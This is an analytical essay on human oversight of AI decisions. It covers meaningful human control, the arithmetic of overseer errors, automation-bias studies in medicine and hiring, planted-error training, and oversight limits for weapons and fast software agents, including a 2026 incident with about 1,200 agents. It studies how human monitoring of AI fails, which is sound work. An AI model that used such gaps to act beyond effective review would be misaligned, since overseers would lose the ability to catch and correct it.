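Philosophers have also asked whether a system's behaviour reflects human reasons at all. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed their account in the debate over autonomous weapons but intended it to apply more widely. They argue that a person can be present, and even press the decisive button, without being in control, because she may have too little information or too few options. They build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that we are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is our own.

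The condition they call tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts those reasons depend on. Getting the right answer isn't enough. They describe a program that told wolves from huskies in photographs by checking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow. It was right about photographs that fitted this pattern, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

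An office can check whether a system responds to the relevant facts by changing one fact in a test case. In a benefits claim, the recommendation should change if the claimant's illness becomes much more severe, but not if her surname changes. MiDAS would have failed this test because it recorded fraud even if a claimant had moved and never seen the questionnaire.

The other condition is tracing. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of doctors, quotes the requirement that a system's actions "be traceable to a proper moral understanding" in at least one person who designs or interacts with it. Responsibility can also be traced to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and drive. Similarly, if the caseworker misses an error because she had no time to read the file, the manager who gave her 200 files is partly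 responsible.

On this account, the caseworker may matter less than we would expect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system can be under meaningful human control even if it does not always follow its operator's reasons, as long as it sufficiently follows those of other relevant people, such as designers or legislators. A benefits system could in principle meet both conditions without a caseworker, or fail them with a caseworker at every screen. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this account with classic control theory in engineering, which focuses on the causal connection between the controller and the machine. Sterz and colleagues' first condition is closer to the engineering view of control.

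It is hard to decide whose reasons count. A finance minister may want the system to prevent wrongful payments, while a disability charity wants it to prevent wrongful rejections. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can agree on the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a system meets it, and that a system under meaningful control can pursue bad goals. An inspector would therefore find their conditions harder to apply than a test of whether the caseworker catches errors.

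*Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review, found no consistent picture in the literature of which conditions are essential for such control. So if an office's contract demands only "meaningful human control", the vendor won't know what it has to provide.

### When an overseer adds errors

An overseer can also make decisions worse, because she will sometimes override a correct recommendation. Suppose the system is wrong on a share *e* of claims. The caseworker catches a share *d* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct recommendations. The final error rate combines the errors she misses with those she introduces:

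final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose she catches 60 percent of the errors and wrongly overrides 3 percent of the correct recommendations. At 200 claims a day, she handles 10,000 in 50 working days.

| | System wrong on 5% of claims | System wrong on 2% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the system | 500 | 200 |
| Errors she corrects | 300 | 120 |
| Errors she misses | 200 | 80 |
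| Errors she introduces | 285 | 294 |
| Final errors | 485 (4.85%) | 374 (3.74%) |

Over 50 days, she reduces the number of wrong decisions by only 15 with the less accurate system, and nearly doubles it with the more accurate one. She reduces errors only if *e* exceeds *f*/(*d* + *f*), which here is about 4.8 percent. A vendor that improves its system can therefore make a slightly useful overseer harmful, even if she works as before.

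The example also shows why nobody should judge her by how often she disagrees. With the more accurate system, she overrides 414 recommendations, or about 4 percent. An inspector might take this as a sign of independent judgment, but 71 percent of her overrides are wrong.

The formula assumes that each claim has only two possible answers, so that overriding a wrong one always produces the right one. If she has to set a payment amount, she may replace one wrong figure with another. If this happened in a third of the 300 cases where she spots an error by the less accurate system, the final number of errors would rise from 485 to 585, more than the system makes by itself.

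It also assumes that *d* and *f* stay the same when the system improves. She might come to trust the system more, and so catch fewer errors but also override fewer correct recommendations. If *d* fell to 40 percent and *f* to 0.5 percent, her review would reduce the more accurate system's errors from 200 to 169, making it useful again. The office therefore has to measure both shares again after a major update.

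Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer collects evidence until she has enough to justify stepping in. If the caseworker acts on weaker evidence, she will catch more errors but also override more correct recommendations. To raise *d* without raising *f*, the office has to help her tell good recommendations from bad ones, for example by giving her more time or clearer information.

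The verdict also depends on treating all errors as equally bad. Suppose the office considers a wrongful rejection five times as bad as a wrongful payment, and the caseworker reviews 10,000 rejections, of which 2 percent are wrong. Without her, the harm is 200 × 5, or 1,000 points. With her, it is 80 × 5 for the wrongful rejections she misses plus 294 for the wrongful payments she makes, or 694. Her review reduces the harm even though it increases the number of errors from 200 to 374, and it would do so whenever a wrongful rejection is more than 2.45 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

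If she reviews 10,000 approvals instead, with the same values of *e*, *d* and *f*, the result reverses and the harm rises from 200 points to 80 + 294 × 5, or 1,550, because she now rejects 294 people who should have been paid. An office with these priorities should let her overturn rejections but not approvals, or have her send the approvals she doubts to someone with more time.

### Dignity, contestability and responsibility

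A defender of human oversight can reply that, besides reducing errors, it can respect people's dignity, let them contest decisions and make someone responsible for the outcome. These are serious reasons for oversight that an error rate doesn't measure.

Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. He also accepts that decisions involving ethics and context need human judgment to be just to the individual. The formula can misrepresent such judgment. Suppose the rules require the office to reject late claims, and the caseworker pays one because the claimant was in intensive care on the day of the deadline. An analyst who treats the rule as the right answer would count this as a wrongful override, but if the law allows exceptions, the caseworker may have made the right decision.

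This is part of an old conflict in public administration. We want officials to apply the same rules to everyone, but also to consider each person's circumstances. Green argues that governments adopt algorithms for consistency and add human overseers for flexibility, often without deciding how much of one they will give up for the other. Until the office decides this, nobody can calculate *f*, because nobody knows which overrides are mistakes.

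To contest a decision, a claimant needs to know why she was rejected and to reach someone who has the time and power to reconsider. An appeals officer who spends an hour with her would meet this need, but a caseworker who confirms the rejection before she hears about it does not.

By Sterz and colleagues' definition, the caseworker is responsible for an error only if she had enough power, knowledge and self-control to prevent it. The office can't give her these by putting her name on the file. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. These feelings don't prove that they were less responsible, but knowledge and causal connection are two of the usual conditions for responsibility.

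Naming an overseer can shield from blame the people who made the more important choices. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face recognition match, representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Green concedes that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers, which is one reason Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before they adopt it.

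Appealing to these values carries a further danger. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) says that human oversight can promote dignity, legitimacy and accountability, and that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they know a human is involved. But claimants can't see how long the caseworker spends on each file, so they may trust the process just as much when she has no time to read anything.

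The reply therefore justifies giving people a role, but not this particular job. The office could better respect claimants' dignity by letting them speak to someone before it rejects their claims, and it could better establish responsibility by making a senior manager accountable for the 200-file quota. If the office still decides that having a person confirm every claim is worth 174 extra wrong decisions in every 10,000, it should tell claimants so, because they will suffer most of the harm.

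## Evidence on how well people catch AI errors

In the benefits-office example, the caseworker caught 60 percent of the system's errors and wrongly overrode 3 percent of its correct recommendations. Those figures were assumptions, but researchers have measured how well real people perform. Green concluded in 2022 that the vast majority of this research suggests people can't reliably do what oversight laws expect of them. Most laboratory experiments support his conclusion, but some of the best evidence from real workplaces does not support it.

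### Omission, commission and lost practice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the software didn't flag it, as when a caseworker pays a claim supported by a forged payslip that the software missed. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, for instance by rejecting a claim that the file shows is valid.

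Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) tested how well students caught a computer aid's errors in a simple flight simulator. The students watched a set of gauges, and some also had an aid that warned of problems. Those with the aid knew that the gauges were always right and the aid sometimes wasn't. When the aid missed a problem, they responded only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about 65 percent of cases.

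In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such mistakes may get worse over time. She was writing about factories and aircraft, where engineers automate a job because they think a machine will do it better, then ask the person it replaced to check that the machine is doing it properly. Operators who no longer do the job lose the skill they need to take over, and they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. They also can't watch closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

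### When the advice is wrong

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, though the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

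| Radiologist's experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are very large, and experience only partly protected against them. But a wrong rating on a scale with several categories isn't always a missed cancer, and a product that was wrong 30 percent of the time probably wouldn't stay in use for long.

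In a study of knee injuries, the AI's mistakes misled clinicians, but its correct answers helped them much more. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, had 40 clinicians look for a torn ligament in 200 MRI scans. In this crossover study, each clinician worked both with and without AI, serving as their own comparison. The researchers attributed 45.5 percent of the errors made with AI to automation bias. Bauer presents this as a failure of the EU AI Act's provision on automation bias.

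He doesn't mention that average accuracy rose from 87.2 percent without AI to 96.4 percent with it. Over 8,000 readings, that is a drop from about 1,020 errors to about 290, including about 130 due to automation bias. A hospital should try to prevent those 130 errors, but giving up the AI to avoid them would have led to about 730 more errors overall.

Language models raise the same problem in a new form, because they can produce fluent arguments for wrong answers. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe their plan for a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They report the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult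 ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians who received only correct advice scored 84.9 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received mixed advice scored 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with correct advice and 76.1 percent with mixed advice. If the wrong recommendations caused this whole difference, the physicians were still right in between half and two-thirds of the cases where ChatGPT was wrong, which is close to the caseworker's assumed 60 percent.

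The trial had no group without AI, so some of the 14-point difference may come from losing good advice rather than believing bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that did measure accuracy without AI. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, because a probability above 10 percent can't rise tenfold.

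### Whether the pair beats its better half

An overseer who misses many errors can still be worth having if she and the system together do better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

The results are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Compared with the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, the combination scored −0.23, a small but statistically significant loss. Compared with people alone, it scored +0.64, a fairly large gain. So people usually did better with AI's help, but they usually didn't help the AI enough to justify including them in the decision on performance grounds.

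The right comparison depends on the options an organisation has. A court that won't let software decide sentences only needs to know whether judges do better with the software than without it. A benefits office that could legally automate simple approvals needs to know whether its caseworkers improve on what the software would decide alone.

The results behind these averages depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two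 together 90 percent.

The meta-analysis suggests that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis can't confirm it, because researchers didn't randomly assign strong or weak participants to the experiments. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers rather than professionals.

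The experiments ended before most of today's language models existed. If the pattern holds, adding a person will make the result worse on more tasks as models improve. A 2024 trial of GPT-4 with 50 physicians is consistent with this pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the model scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it missed most of the improvement it could have given them.

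*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a later trial with much more encouraging results for AI assistance. Among 60 physicians with AI training, those using GPT-4o scored about 71 percent and those without it about 43 percent. Both groups had received the training, so training alone cannot explain the difference. The comparison group also scored far lower than its counterpart in the earlier GPT-4 trial, so there was more room for improvement.

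### Overseers who know about the problem

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight stops an AI system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 volunteers do sums and play a game in which they could return money to a lender. They then trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" models used both and strongly favoured men and, to a smaller extent, Germans.

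Next, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these volunteers. The researchers randomly gave each professional the fair model, the generic model or no AI, and paid them according to how one of the volunteers they chose had performed. They told professionals who had a model which kind it was, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

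The professionals followed the fair and generic models to about the same extent. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, and they favoured men with the generic one. The generic model also shifted their choices against Italians, while the fair model did not remove the existing nationality bias.

Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. They point out that even when a model's advice clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the model. Both descriptions are partly right, since people can disregard most of a system's advice and still be influenced by it enough to change which group gets the jobs.

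The experiment is better evidence about participants' motives than about whether they can detect discrimination, because the researchers had told them about the discrimination. The generic models were more accurate in the researchers' own checks, so a professional who cared mainly about her pay had a reason to follow them. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness. Training them to recognise bias wouldn't solve that, so their employer would have to make fairness part of the job and check whether they were acting on it.

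### Where people have done better

The best-known favourable case comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. After the county introduced the tool, a technical fault made it show wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

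These were real decisions by experienced staff, and nobody had planted the errors for an experiment. Staff were less likely to follow erroneous scores, but they may still have missed some. The corrected score was only a prediction, so the study can't show that each override was best for the child.

Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the same county's workers narrowed the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated. The algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percent, and the workers' decisions reduced it to 9 percent. This contrasts with the hiring experiment, in which people took on a model's bias, though a smaller gap doesn't prove that the workers' decisions were more accurate.

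The strongest evidence for combining people with AI comes from breast screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

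Radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers at screening, compared with 262 in the standard group, and did 44 percent fewer readings. False alarms were about equally common. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between a clear mammogram and the next screening. The difference could be due to chance, although some press reports called it a 12 percent reduction. The trial did establish that screening with AI was not appreciably worse on this measure.

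The trial also reported that sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. The increase comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers that radiologists found at screening, some of which might never have harmed the women. Still, AI let one radiologist do what two had done, with no sign of more missed cancers. The trial tested the whole arrangement that a hospital would buy, but it doesn't show how often a radiologist rejected a wrong suggestion.

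Another workplace trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot. Researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which consultations the chatbot had helped prepare, and did little better than guessing. The paper calls this compelling evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's output. That seems too strong, because if the chatbot usually wrote what the doctors would have written anyway, the notes would look the same whether or not they had checked its work.

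### Losing the skill

Bainbridge's worry about lost practice has some support from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

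A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients. If AI caused it, hospitals would have to weigh it against the benefits of AI, especially because the software will sometimes be unavailable.

But the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things changed at the same time. The total number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found before they had AI. Their skills may have declined so much that the software couldn't make up for it, but a heavier workload or healthier patients would explain the figures just as well.

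A trial could settle this by assigning some doctors to work with AI for a year and others to work without it, then testing both groups unaided. Until someone runs one, the colonoscopy study is a good reason to measure people's unaided performance regularly, though it is only weak grounds for rejecting AI.

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports experiments in which people came to rely more over time on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that helped them think a problem through. People who had come to rely on such a system were worse at spotting its later mistakes, even obvious ones. They may simply have stopped checking, which an employer could probably reverse more quickly than a loss of skill.

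### What separates success from failure

No single study varied every feature of an overseer's job, so comparisons between studies can only suggest which ones matter.

Independent information probably helps most. Allegheny's workers knew what the caller had said, which the algorithm didn't use. The professionals in the hiring experiment saw only the facts the model had used, so they could weigh them differently but not add new ones. But independent information is useless if people stop consulting it. Dratsch's radiologists had the mammogram in front of them and still accepted wrong suggestions.

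The meta-analysis and the radiologists' results by experience both suggest that skill at the task matters too. Before assigning caseworkers to oversight, an office can therefore have them decide a few hundred past claims without the system and compare their accuracy with the system's on the same claims. If the system is far more accurate, the caseworkers will probably do more good in another role than confirming its decisions. If they are more accurate than the system on one kind of claim, they should concentrate on that kind.

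The evidence that time pressure makes people worse at catching AI errors is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate how much of a tissue sample was tumour, first alone and then with AI. In 7 percent of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check. The time an overseer needs therefore probably depends on what she has to check.

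People also need to find out when they were wrong. The professionals in the hiring experiment complained that without feedback on results they couldn't judge the AI's performance or their own. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and potential biases. The hiring experiment didn't test that recommendation, and experience alone may not be enough. In another experiment, described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people failed to learn to disregard a poor algorithm over several rounds, even with an explanation of how it worked. In a benefits office, feedback would at least require telling caseworkers which of their decisions an appeals officer had reversed.

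### Explanations and confidence displays

Gaube and colleagues write that explanations and information about a system's uncertainty may be prerequisites for effective oversight. In the meta-analysis, however, neither significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. An average over many designs can hide some that work, so individual trials are also worth examining.

In a trial reported in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave several hundred American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' unaided accuracy was 73 percent. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced it, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the 2.3-point improvement could have been due to chance. The highlighted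 areas should have made clinicians suspicious, but noticing the problem required knowing what a sensible pattern looked like.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that radiologists who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. A radiologist can check a statement such as "the edge of this mass is irregular" against the image. This is consistent with a Stanford analysis, cited by Spatola, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only if using them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to make the effort. However, written reasoning is not always safe, because a model can also give persuasive reasons for a wrong answer.

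*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the most promising result for confidence displays. The trial had nearly the same design as the earlier one with planted errors, but used 72 physicians trained in AI and ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

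The rating averaged the judgments of three language models from different families. Such models may easily detect an error that a researcher planted in another model's answer, but they are less likely to detect one they would have made themselves. If they miss it, the physician would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. The next trial should use errors that ChatGPT makes naturally.

### Judging before seeing the output

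An overseer could record her own decision before seeing the system's, as the triage nurse did in the example of an operating control. In a study with 199 participants, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and two similar ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion. The methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less. An employer can expect staff to complain, or to type in anything to get to the system's answer.

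People who answer before seeing the AI's advice may also reject good advice. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Judging first can increase both the errors an overseer catches and the correct recommendations she overrides, so it suits tasks she does at least as well as the system. Like deciding some claims without a recommendation, it also keeps her in practice, which can make it useful even if it doesn't improve her current decisions.

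### Training and planted errors

In one trial, physicians followed wrong AI advice even after 20 hours of training, which suggests that general courses on AI don't protect enough against this mistake. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course helped.

Better evidence supports letting people experience the system's failures during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Participants who saw the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. They still didn't check everything they should have, and the study was too small to show how many wrong diagnoses such training would prevent.

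An employer can continue such training on the job by planting errors. People tend to miss things they rarely see. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Someone checking an accurate AI system is in the second situation, because the system's errors are rare. Airports deal with a similar problem by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, then telling the screener that the weapon was a test.

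Suppose a caseworker reviews 200 claims a day and the system is wrong about four of them. If the office adds six claims with planted errors, she will face ten errors a day instead of four, and can find out immediately whether she caught the six. The office can also measure how well she catches planted errors, but it would need about 92 of them, or 16 working days, to estimate a catch rate of around 60 percent to within ten points. She may learn to recognise planted errors, so the office should base them on mistakes the system has really made. It also has to remove the planted errors before anyone loses a payment.

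No trial has yet shown that planted errors make people better at overseeing AI in a hospital or a benefits office. Planted errors are still worth using because they measure how well people oversee the AI.

### Dividing the work

Developers can try to withhold bad advice instead of helping people resist it. The clinicians in the knee study were most often misled by AI outputs within a particular range. Wang and colleagues estimated that withholding those outputs would have reduced automation bias by 41.7 percent, or about 55 of the 130 errors. They calculated this from existing readings and didn't test it on new clinicians. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) explores the same idea for patient groups for whom a model is less accurate, using a second model to decide which predictions the clinician shouldn't see.

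Withholding the AI's advice helps only if the clinician can manage without it. If the AI is unreliable on the hardest scans, she will have to read those alone, and years of help with the easy ones may have weakened her ability to do so.

A more radical division is handover, in which people get only the cases where the system's confidence is low. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) trained a program to choose, for each mammogram, between an AI's verdict and the radiologists'. On past British screening data, it would have cut false alarms by 25 percent without missing more cancers, and reduced the radiologists' workload by 66 percent. Because the study used old cases, it couldn't show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the difficult ones. The meta-analysis included just three experiments in which researchers divided a task between people and AI in advance. The average gain was 0.22,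 which could have been due to chance.

An office can also catch some of the system's confident errors by giving caseworkers a random sample of the claims it was confident about, without showing them its answers. If the caseworkers disagree with the system more often than they used to, someone should investigate before it decides any more claims on its own.

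## Oversight of weapons and software agents that act faster than people

The caseworker with 200 claims a day had 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each, which was enough to read part of a file. Some AI systems leave their overseers a few seconds per decision, or no time at all, and training and clearer displays can't do much to make up for the lack of time.

### How much one reviewer can examine

Suppose a system makes *N* decisions an hour and a proper review takes *t* seconds. A reviewer who looks at every decision has 3,600/*N* seconds for each. If she spends *t* seconds on each review, she can examine a share of 3,600/(*N* × *t*) of the decisions. The table assumes a proper review takes five minutes.

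| Decisions per hour | Seconds available for each | Share one reviewer can examine properly | Reviewers needed to examine all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 300 | 100% | 1 |
| 60 | 60 | 20% | 5 |
| 600 | 6 | 2% | 50 |
| 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.2% | 500 |

The average time for reviewing a decision can be much longer than the time available in the busiest hour. An officer who reviews 160 proposals in an eight-hour shift has an average of three minutes for each, but if 100 of them arrive in one hour during an attack, she has 36 seconds for each of those.

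Hiring more reviewers helps with volume but not with reaction time. If a ship detects a missile 21 kilometres away, flying towards it at 700 metres per second, the crew has 30 seconds before it hits, however many officers are on duty.

Software agents can produce more than one person can quickly review. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 583 hours, or more than 14 working weeks, to look through them.

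### The assumption that someone can supervise

The last of the eight testing assumptions that Richard and colleagues identified is that an operator can control the system. The operator must have an accurate idea of what the system is doing, and the awareness, authority and time to prevent unacceptable behaviour. These requirements are close to the power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer, but they also include time.

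The properties that make agents hard to test also make this assumption less reliable. An agent can keep memories, change its priorities, combine tools in new ways and vary from run to run, so the operator's understanding of it goes out of date and she can't learn in advance which actions to watch for. When it delegates work to other agents, she also has more activity to follow and less time to catch a mistake before it has consequences.

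Research on older kinds of automation gives some support to these worries. In the studies that Richard and colleagues cite, more automation usually improves routine performance and lowers workload, but people recover less well when the automation fails. When people supervise a system remotely, the time they have to intervene predicts how well they take over, often better than their experience does.

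Richard and colleagues describe an officer who approves an agent's proposals for moving military units. The agent's speed determines how many proposals she must check, and she has the least time for each when the fighting is most intense. Her approval rate will rise if the agent improves or if she stops reading the proposals. Richard and colleagues recommend recording which proposals officers reject and why. That would help, but as with the caseworker, someone would also have to plant wrong proposals to find out how many she approves.

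They don't assess what evidence could justify this assumption again. Gathering that evidence would require experiments with human operators and knowledge of how well the agent normally performs, since otherwise nobody can tell whether an operator trusts it too much. So militaries promise human oversight of agents before anyone has worked out how to show that it's effective.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

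The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it last revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) cites some homing missiles that lock on after launch as an example of semi-autonomous weapons.

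The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, although people often assume it does. A commander could exercise this judgment by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that will choose its own target an hour later.

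Harvard International Human Rights Clinic's *New US policy on autonomous weapons flawed* objects that neither the old nor the new version of the directive makes clear which level of human judgment is appropriate, and that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA. The Pentagon could rightly answer that no single level would suit both a ship's missile defences and a drone that attacks people in a town, but an inspector still needs a definite standard for each weapon, and the word "appropriate" doesn't supply one.

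The testing requirement is firmer, and it is very close to the demand for demonstrated performance. Engineers must put weapons through rigorous verification and validation and realistic operational tests. In its summary of the policy, the Department of Defense says a weapon must have demonstrated qualities including performance and reliability "under realistic conditions".

But the directive excludes systems that aren't weapons. An AI agent that only recommends targets therefore seems to fall outside it, even if a commander has 20 seconds to consider each recommendation and accepts them all.

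### Changes in 2026

The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg described the document in June, in an article that NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future contrasts current systems, in which a person initiates actions, with ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter also says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems".

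Bloomberg called these passages of the doctrine the clearest sign yet that the Pentagon was focused on removing people from life-and-death decisions. That seems too strong, since the passages describe what the military may need later. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which may accurately describe current practice. It is more worrying that the doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-assisted decisions but doesn't provide any.

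President Trump ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 on June 5. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) asks for an update that reflects AI's growing capabilities and ensures that AI systems respect "the chain of command and operational authorities". A fully autonomous weapon would respect the chain of command if a general with the proper authority ordered its launch, even if no human judged each use of force.

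According to Bloomberg, the Pentagon had 90 days, so its deadline was about September 3. It doesn't appear to have published a new directive by early December, which leaves the 2023 version as the public standard.

The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The Pentagon was already in such a dispute with Anthropic. AP reports that the company wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use the company's products in any way it considered lawful. Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Anthropic's chatbot, Hegseth sought to label the company a supply-chain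 risk, and Anthropic sued.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, a claim that tests could support or refute. Hegseth's position was about who sets military policy. A government has good reason not to let a supplier do that, but being right about who decides wouldn't make the model more reliable.

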